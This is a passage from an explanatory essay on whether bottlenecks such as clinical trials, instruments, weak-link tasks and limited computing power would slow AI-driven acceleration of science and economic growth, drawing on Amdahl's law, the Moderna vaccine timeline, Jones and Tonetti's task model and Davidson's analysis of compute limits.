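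The two estimates do not match that closely. A tenfold speed-up fits a century of progress into ten years, and fitting it into five would require a serial share of 5% or less. A serial share of 10%, which is an illustrative guess, allows a tenfold speed-up only if routine work becomes infinitely fast. If routine work goes ten times as fast, the speed-up Liang calls plausible, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, and a century of progress takes 19 years.

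Liang acknowledges that an AI system thinking a hundred times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of the chain of insights in a few days. The wait for experiments and trials, which his model leaves out, would remain. He notes that even if AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years.

### A vaccine in eleven months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how long the steps can take even when everyone is hurrying. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccine on 18 December.

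| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials, until the large trial began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, until Moderna applied to the FDA | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Design took 2 of the 342 days, so an AI system that could design the vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by less than 1%. The 2-day figure is slightly misleading, because much of the thinking had happened years before. According to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, earlier work on related viruses such as SARS and MERS had made it possible to quickly identify the virus's spike protein as the target.

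The large trial's rules limited how fast it could go. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) explains that participants received two doses 28 days apart. The main analysis counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no infection could count until six weeks after a participant joined. The FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have been followed for two months after the second dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, and a shorter period would have given little confidence that protection would last.

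Even if all 30,000 participants had joined on the first day, 27 July, they could not have reached two months of follow-up until about 24 October. Moderna's final analysis used data up to 21 November. Enrolling everyone on the first day would therefore have cut about four weeks from a wait of nearly four months.

The trial also depended on people falling ill. Its plan required 151 cases of COVID-19 before the final analysis, and by 21 November there had been 196, 185 of them in the placebo group. More participants or a worse epidemic would have produced cases sooner. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed about ten times as many participants or ten times as long.

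As a rule of thumb, the number of patients a trial needs to detect a benefit also falls with the square of the benefit's size. If one drug extends life by two months on average and another by eight, a trial of the better drug needs about a sixteenth as many patients, other things being equal. This supports Amodei's argument that better drugs would have quicker trials. But although a smaller trial saves money and recruitment time, each patient still takes as long to respond to treatment.

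The speed of the vaccine also shows that much of the time normally spent on development is avoidable. *Accelerating vaccine trials* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2021) puts the usual time at five to ten years, most of it spent on clinical trials. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) describes four ways to shorten development, none of which requires cells or patients to respond faster. More money reduces the queues for funding and approval. Researchers can work in parallel, as some teams did by continuing animal studies while testing their vaccines on people. Companies can take financial risks, such as paying for the next trial before they know the result of the last. Regulators can improve their procedures, for example by reviewing each part of an application as it arrives.

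Amodei thinks the vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine. Two months after the first volunteer's dose was mid-May. Moderna announced interim results from its first trial on 18 May, according to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded it, but the trial was too small to show whether the vaccine prevented disease. Authorization at that point might have saved many lives, but it would have saved time by accepting weaker evidence rather than by getting the same evidence faster. Hanney and colleagues regard some delay as desirable for this reason.

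### Effects that take years to appear

Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner. Many cancer trials now measure how long patients go before their disease gets worse, rather than how long they live. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* (2021) cites an analysis in which this substitute saved a median of only about 11 months. It is also often a poor guide to survival. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), a review of cancer drugs approved on such substitutes found that only 14% later demonstrated a survival benefit. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer after one trial in which it slowed the disease's progression, then withdrew that approval when further trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and more side effects.

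A better understanding of cancer could produce better substitutes for survival as a trial outcome. But researchers can confirm that a substitute predicts survival only by comparing the two, so the first test of each substitute takes as long as the trials it is meant to replace.

Aging is harder still. Amodei predicts that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150 years within his 5-to-10-year period, but admits in a footnote that people may not know by then whether it has worked. To find out sooner, researchers would need reliable early measures of the whole aging process. A treatment might be in use decades before anyone could confirm its full effect.

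Human genetic enhancement has the clearest fixed delay, because children have to grow up, and that takes longer than the whole period of Amodei's forecast. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. They will turn 18 in 2036. If doctors had a perfect method of raising intelligence in embryos today, in December 2026, the first child would be born in the autumn of 2027, reach adulthood in 2045 and probably not finish a doctorate until the 2050s.

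The delay is longer if the method needs improvement. If doctors wait to see how one group of children turns out as adults before treating the next, each round takes about two decades. They would learn much more from each round by enrolling ten thousand families instead of ten, but each round would take just as long.

Doctors could avoid some of the wait for children to grow up. Tests at age eight would give an early but imperfect estimate of adult ability. For a genetic disease that kills infants, doctors would know within months whether screening embryos had worked. Biologists might learn to run several rounds of selection on cells in a dish, so that only the last round produces a child, though that child would still have to grow up. A treatment that enhanced adults instead of embryos would avoid the wait completely.

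### Fields limited by instruments and fields limited by thought

External constraints slow some fields much more than others. Yudkowsky cites particle physics and astronomy as fields limited by their instruments, because accelerators and space telescopes are expensive and slow to build. He suggests that if all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would still have to wait for telescope time. Mathematics was at the opposite extreme in 2013, limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians could think.

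For the fields in between, his evidence is that laboratories close at night, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their equipment. This is suggestive, but an experiment may still be running in a closed laboratory, as when cells grow in an incubator overnight. Researchers also spend much of the day preparing samples and repairing equipment. If a laboratory closes because people have to sleep, robots that could do this manual work might help as much as faster thinking would.

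Yudkowsky adds that tools may be slow partly because there has been little reason to speed them up. While human thought limited the pace of research, a faster robot arm did little to speed up a laboratory's work. Once tools become the limit, people will invest in better ones. However, he notes that new instruments take much longer to build than new software, so the delay could still matter in a fast intelligence explosion.

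Yudkowsky suggested that if AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would probably follow very soon. The AI system AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures so well that its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but no such nanotechnology has followed. This is weak evidence against his argument, because he had in mind a general AI that could also work out what to do next, and AlphaFold is a specialized program. But even with good predictions, researchers still have to make and test new molecules.

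Progress in 2026 fits the contrast between mathematics and laboratory science. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, points out that mathematicians can propose, develop and check an idea entirely inside a computer. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

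DeBardeleben describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, such as new uses for existing drugs. Researchers still had to test its proposals in a laboratory to find out whether they were right, and experts chose which ones to test.

Even in mathematics, work remains after a model produces a proof. DeBardeleben notes that some of OpenAI's proofs had no computer-checked version, and that checking, correcting and absorbing so many results had become the slow part. He expects four things to remain scarce when reasoning is plentiful: good judgment about which ideas to pursue, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

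He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The program chooses six to make but has instrument time to test only two. Proposing 100,000 compositions instead would not increase the number of tests, though it might give researchers two better candidates to test.

DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose instruments and data would become more valuable if he is right. He raises a serious objection to his own argument, that choosing and checking ideas also involve reasoning, so AI should make both easier. He answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made.

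### Whether better minds need fewer experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the unaccelerated steps take a fixed amount of time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think their own shopping analogy misleads by assuming the same. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement argues that thinking can replace some experiments. A better scientist might find the answer in existing data, invent a faster test, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. They might also run several experiments at once and disentangle the results afterwards, or build equipment that runs experiments faster. An engineer can sometimes skip a test by building a device that works whichever theory is true, as the designers of early GPS satellites did by making them work with or without Einstein's corrections to their clocks.

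People already plan more carefully when experiments are slow or expensive. Programmers test constantly because testing software takes little time or money. Engineers who build space probes can't launch a new one for every idea, so they think much harder beforehand and fit the probe with instruments they can use for many experiments. The number of experiments a project needs therefore depends partly on how much time and money each one takes. But probe designers work with physics they understand very well, and nobody can predict a new drug's effects on the human body nearly as confidently.

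Einstein's general theory of relativity is the supplement's main example of how much can be learned from existing data. Astronomers first tested the theory on new observations in 1919, when they measured how the Sun bent starlight during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this wait held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. They put the wait at eight years, but Einstein completed the theory only in November 1915. The example is a good one, though astronomers had to spend a long time collecting the data on Mercury. Thinking can get more, perhaps far more, out of old observations than people have managed, but it can't replace observations that nobody has collected, such as those of a new molecule's long-term effects.

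Replacing one good test with many poor ones also has a limit. Averaging 100 quick tests makes the error ten times smaller if the errors are random, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share. A hundred studies in mice can establish precisely what a drug does to mice, but its effect in people may still be different. Likewise, measuring the growth of tumors more precisely would not show whether the cancer drugs improve survival.

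The supplement's historical case is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, and finished two years early. This shows that work can go much faster once people improve the slow step. But the project as a whole went about 1.15 times faster than planned (15/13), because most of the time had passed before the improved methods were in use. Faster minds might have developed those methods much sooner, but they would still have had to build the machines.

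Simulation is often the most promising substitute for experiments in cases like DeBardeleben's search for a material, where it rules out thousands of candidates before anyone makes one. Its accuracy depends on the measurements behind it. A simulation of a well-studied metal may be reliable enough to replace most tests, but researchers would need years of data before they knew when a simulation of a human immune system predicts correctly.

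Better predictions can save a lot of time without shortening any trial. Hanney and colleagues report that about 90% or more of vaccine candidates fail during development. If each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of success, a trial takes a year, and a company tests one candidate at a time, it will need ten years on average to find one that works. If AI can choose candidates with a one-in-two chance, the average falls to two years. With perfect predictions it falls to one year, and it cannot fall further while regulators require a trial.

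A company could also test ten of the weaker candidates at once. It would then have a 65% chance of at least one success in the first year, at ten times the cost. Better predictions therefore help most where trials are expensive or must run one after another.

If AI predicted trial results correctly for long enough, regulators might accept shorter trials or waive some. But they would first have to compare its predictions with the results of completed trials, and for a drug meant to prevent a disease of old age, those results could take decades.

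## Inputs that cannot replace one another

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that nobody can accelerate set a minimum time for the whole process. Economists study a similar limit on quantities. If AI made software free, builders would still need electricians to wire houses. Extra software can't replace electricians, so their supply would still limit how many houses get finished. The tasks an economy does worst can therefore hold back everything else.

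How much a scarce input limits production depends on how easily people can use more of another input instead. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5.

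### The production function

Economists often describe production with the formula

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output and K and L are the amounts of two inputs, usually capital (such as machines and buildings) and labor. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how important K is. The number r fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which stays the same however much of each input there is.

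If the elasticity is above 1, the economy can produce output with only one of the inputs, and an unlimited supply of either makes output unlimited. If it is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a). Output is then zero if either input is missing, but enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, and the amount of each input sets a maximum output, however much of the other is available. An elasticity of 0 means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

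With two equally weighted tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, a is 0.5 and r is −1, so the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If the first task becomes infinitely productive, 0.5/K falls to zero and output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2.

| Elasticity | First task 2 times as productive | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
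| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | Unlimited |

Elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2 give fairly similar results when productivity doubles, but enormously different results when it improves a hundredfold. People who accept the same evidence from ordinary price changes can therefore still disagree a lot about AI.

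The example also assumes that the people who used to do the first task now do nothing. If they all moved to the second task and doubled the amount done, output would double again, to 4, but it would still have a ceiling.

### O-rings, string quartets and computers

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the shuttle launched in record cold, which made the seals brittle, and they leaked. In Kremer's theory, a product is worth much less if workers get any one step wrong. If a product needs ten steps and workers get each right 90% of the time, only about 35% of the products will work. Making nine of the steps perfect raises this to 90%, and the firm can then raise it further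 only by improving the tenth.

William Baumol noticed in the 1960s how this kind of dependence affects prices. Four musicians take as long to play a Mozart quartet as they did in Mozart's time, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Concert halls must still pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, a growing share of their spending goes to an activity whose productivity hardly improves, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) describes it as growth limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

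The same thing happens in the two-task example. At first, each task accounts for half of all income, and making the first task 1% more productive raises output by about 0.5%. Once the first task is ten times as productive, it accounts for 9% of income, and another 1% improvement raises output by about 0.09%.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that rate stayed about the same while computing power grew enormously.

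Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that computers' share of US business income was about 3.7% before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, 4.3% at its height and 3.0% recently. The later fall is what we would expect for an input that keeps getting cheaper when the elasticity is below 1. The share probably rose earlier because firms gave computers work that people used to do. The example of computers shows that a huge improvement in one input can have a modest overall effect. It is a weaker guide to AI, because a desktop computer could never take over the job of choosing the matrix.

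Weak links also exist within a single job. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but according to Jones's May 2026 slides, there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work. In Jones's view, automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise the wages of the people who do the rest, whereas automating all of them pushes wages down.

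Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as a further stage of automation, in which capital replaces labor at more and more of the tasks that produce goods and ideas. The tasks that produce ideas include reading, forming hypotheses and running experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between those tasks is below 1, the ones that still need people limit how fast new ideas appear, even if machines do the rest instantly. But Aghion, Jones and Jones also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Economists have since applied the same function to AI laboratories, with researchers and computing power as the two inputs.

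### Jones and Tonetti's task model

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti quantified this theory by estimating how much past growth came from automation. They then used the results to simulate future growth.

In their model, production needs a fixed range of tasks. Within a task, machines can replace people completely, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is a weak link. Inventions appear as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

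In this model, the gains from automation come from machines improving faster than the workers they replace. Suppose a clerk costs $40 an hour and processes 10 invoices, or $4 per invoice. A machine costs $10 an hour and processes 2, or $5 per invoice, so the firm employs the clerk. When the machine improves to 2.5 invoices an hour, it also costs $4 per invoice and the firm switches. The switch itself saves nothing, but the firm saves money later as the machine keeps improving much faster than the clerk would have.

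Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite a review that put the elasticity between capital and labor at about 0.3, and other studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. Because these figures include a firm's freedom to move tasks from people to machines, Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) mentions other estimates, some below 1 and some above.

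### How much past growth came from automation

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor don't explain. Jones and Tonetti split its growth as follows:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. In US private business, productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital earned about 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying this by capital's share of income gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth, because the baseline contributed about −0.1 points at most.

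They also ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving. As in the two-task example, those machines would have earned a shrinking share of income, and further improvements would have added less and less. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, so in this account growth depends on continually automating new tasks.

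To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones firms had automated by various dates. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

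Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their conclusions depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. The baseline could then have accounted for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth.

Their main assumption is that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labor as the average task that people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and vice versa. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing, but not at long calculations. People calculate slowly, so a firm without computers has to pay for many hours of calculation, and calculation is one of the first tasks it automates.

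The assumption matters because automation frees workers to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which makes them look more productive. The more labor each newly automated task had needed, the more of the measured rise in labor productivity comes from this effect. If firms had instead automated tasks that needed little labor, improvements in people would account for more of past growth and machines for less. Jones and Tonetti note that other economists could test the assumption.

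### The simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Part of each year's output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and more money goes to research, which leads to further automation.

The March 2026 version of the simulation uses two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth is over 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

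Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy. The model includes no land or natural resources, and Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create more of those. The model's useful result is how long growth takes to become very fast.

Each simulation has three versions: in the first, machines eventually do every task; in the second, the share left to people shrinks toward zero without reaching it; and in the third, people always do 3% of tasks. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. But in the simulation based on private business, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so observers could watch growth rise for decades without learning whether it would eventually explode.

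Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary and have changed them several times. In their January 2026 slides for a talk on the same paper, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and only the historical pattern, and projected incomes 19% above trend in 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version later than March, with an elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest case. That version has a lower elasticity but faster growth, so other changes must have outweighed the greater drag from weak links.

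### Why the explosion takes decades

Growth can accelerate without limit and still take a long time to become noticeable. Suppose an economy starts out growing by 2% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The first doubling of output takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third about 6. All the later doublings also happen within 50 years of the start, so the first doubling takes up half of the total time.

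Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. If it is above 1, growth explodes, and if it is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. The example above has a Φ of 2. They give an approximate formula:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

Here h is the rate at which people improve (set to 0.5%), x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, and g is the economy's current growth rate (set to 3%). A lower elasticity reduces Φ because faster machines add less to total output while people still do some of the tasks.

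In the March version, Φ is about 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the faster one. Jones summarizes the results in his slides as growth that could explode, "but slowly!" With a Φ of 0.95, growth would settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Even with a Φ of about 2, the weak links take some 40 years to disappear.

Jones warns that weak links may bring harm sooner even as they delay the benefits. People have to improve nearly every link to make a chain much stronger, but breaking one link ruins it. An AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for economic growth, yet somebody could use it to hack the financial system.

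### Replies from AI optimists

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made an earlier case for rapid growth in their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. People can invest in more machines, but they can't produce more workers the same way, so each new machine eventually adds less to output. AI that could do people's work would remove this limit. An economy could then double its machines and its workers together, which alone would double its output. The larger economy would also produce more ideas, so output would more than double, and growth would accelerate.

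Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the view that growth will become explosive, including production bottlenecks and regulation. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident in explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the basic mechanism, since growth explodes in their own model once machines can do everything, but they disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about what happens before then.

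In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to Jones and Tonetti's January figures. He considers their method reasonable for measuring past automation, but he thinks the forecast won't persuade optimists because little in the model is specific to AI, and an economist could have written down its basic parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes.

In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey reasonably expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest because weak links earn a growing share of income. But medicine, education and construction have offered large rewards for decades and still improved slowly, so strong incentives will help only if research can solve the problem.

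Coey also notes that the model has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI systems improving AI. All research goes through the general economy, where a discovery raises output and the extra output pays for more research. An AI company might complete the same loop much faster with its own software and chips. AI may also change the formula for research progress. If it helps scientists find and combine earlier work, past discoveries will do more to speed up new ones, and better choices of experiment could reduce wasted effort. Coey admits that the evidence for this is still mostly anecdotal.

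His most important suggestion is to add a third input, digital workers, which companies could accumulate by investing in AI. In the model's equations, however, a digital worker is another kind of machine. Adding it changes the forecast only if it is good at the tasks that still need people. The suggestion therefore amounts to a claim that AI will automate the remaining tasks sooner than past machines would have.

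Finally, Coey points out that people often use AI to do a task better rather than handing the task over. In the model, better machines do not help with tasks that people still do. But if AI makes nurses or electricians more productive, it strengthens a weak link without replacing anyone.

Coey objects that AI may not follow any historical pattern, though he concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. The March version partly addresses this, since its faster case treats AI as a break with the past. But that case still assumes that the whole economy will follow the history of the computer industry.

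### Elasticity and the last tasks

These arguments mix two disagreements. One is about the elasticity, which determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. The other is about how soon machines will do those tasks. To separate the two, suppose that some tasks become infinitely productive while the amount of every other task stays the same. If the improved tasks used to earn a share s of income, Jones and Tonetti's formula multiplies output by

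(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Software, 2% of income | One third of income | One half | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.1 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 3.6 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 | 8,000 | Unlimited |

Free, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% richer even at an elasticity of 0.5. The column for one third uses Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate for all cognitive work. In his published essay, Jones instead assumes that cognitive work is half of the economy's inputs, and Conversable Economist reports a gain of 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. These figures are probably too low because they are calculated as if displaced workers stayed idle, as in the first version of the two-task example.

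The elasticity of substitution matters a great deal while a few tasks remain unautomated, but not once machines do everything. With 95% of the economy automated, output could double or rise twentyfold or more, depending on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2, automating 99.99% of the economy would raise output only tenfold, and nearly all of the possible gain would come from automating the last 0.01%.

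The formula for Φ allows a similar comparison for growth. The table uses the main elasticities from three successive versions of Jones and Tonetti's work and the automation rates from the two simulations in the March version.

| Elasticity | Φ if firms automate 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | Φ if they automate 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

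Raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases Φ by about half, while raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% a year roughly doubles it. Near the boundary, the elasticity can still determine whether growth explodes. At the historical automation rate, growth eventually explodes with an elasticity of 0.5 but not with 0.2. At 4% a year, it explodes at all three elasticities.

Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use an elasticity of 0.5 in three scenarios for 2030. AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of the work that people did before it, and cuts the cost of that work by 26%, 36% or 55%. US output is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, so the gain varies twentyfold even though the elasticity is the same. However, the scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out advances in robotics. The elasticity might matter more later, when physical work is the main work left.

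Bayesian Investor states the second disagreement most clearly. He accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks robots will be able to do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. He expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks would then stop mattering, and other limits, such as energy, would constrain growth. His evidence is that AI has improved quickly at cognitive tasks, and he assumes that physical tasks will follow.

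This dispute therefore depends more on when the last tasks are automated, and the speed of AI progress alone doesn't determine that. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist. Two people can expect the same robot in 2030 and still disagree about how many years businesses will need to build and adopt it.

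Which tasks count as essential may also depend on the kind of growth being measured. Suppose robots could do everything, but people still insisted on human nurses and athletes. Factories, mines and power stations could expand very quickly without human labor. But as manufactured goods became almost free, people would spend most of their income on nursing and sport, and measured economic growth would slow to the rate at which those services improved. Human labor would then limit GDP growth, but not the production of more robots.

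## Computing power as the bottleneck in AI research

To find out whether an idea improves an AI model, a laboratory usually has to train one model with the idea and one without it, then compare them. This takes chips as well as researchers. The laboratory also needs chips to train the models it releases, serve customers and, increasingly, run AI systems that do research themselves. It can quickly copy better software onto every chip it owns, but new chips come from factories that take years to build. Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is therefore about how much automated researchers could speed up AI progress if the number of chips stayed the same.

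In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that a single bottleneck might be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. He applies Amdahl's law to self-improvement. The parts of an algorithm that an AI system cannot speed up limit how much faster the whole algorithm can run. Better hardware needs mines, factories and a great deal of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

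Thorstad writes at one point that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and at another that it is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The second claim is much stronger. Suppose algorithms now become three times as efficient every year, and a bottleneck keeps research from ever going more than ten times as fast as it does today. Progress would stop accelerating when it reached that speed, so in a sense the explosion would have halted. But a year at that speed would bring ten years of progress at today's rate, making algorithms 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as efficient. If research could go only twice as fast, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year.

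These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find, which would slow progress again once research had reached its maximum speed. Thorstad makes that point separately, and it supports his case because the hypothesis he attacks requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But someone who worries about ten years of progress in one year needs to know how much the bottleneck limits the speed of research.

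### Davidson's cap

People who expect computing power to be the limit argue that machine learning is an empirical field, in which researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Automated researchers could waste less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, but only up to a point. After that, extra researchers would be waiting for results. Each advance would also need more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow.

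Tom Davidson tried to answer this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is one that better algorithms drive without any new hardware. Davidson first made the objection precise with the production function that economists use for capital and labor. Here K is research compute, L is the thinking that people and AI systems do, and the output Y is the pace of software progress. With equal weights and K fixed at 1, the formula is

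Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

If r is negative, L^r approaches zero as L grows, and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/r). With r = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so progress could be at most 32 times as fast, even with unlimited labor. With r = −1, the limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would only double the pace.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
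|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | Unlimited |

Researchers at Epoch AI had made the objection using an r of about −0.4, from a study of American factories. That value gives a cap of about 6. Davidson had heard of economic estimates of r from −1.2 to −0.15, which give caps from about 2 to about 100.

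Davidson counts progress as an explosion if "effective training compute" grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. This measure treats better algorithms as extra chips, so an algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the computing power doubles effective compute. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a 100,000-fold gain takes ten and a half years. Achieving it within one year would require research to average more than ten times its normal speed. An r of −0.4 rules out that speed, but an r of −0.2 does not.

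### Why the cap may be higher

Davidson thinks the estimates from other industries are a poor guide. Economists often measure r where the ratio of labor to capital varies by only a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. Under the formula, doubling labor alone raises the pace by a factor of 1.40 if r is −0.2 and 1.41 if r is 0. These would be hard to distinguish in real data, yet an r of −0.2 implies a cap of 32 and an r of 0 implies no cap. This is a good reason to distrust the low caps, but it isn't evidence for a high one.

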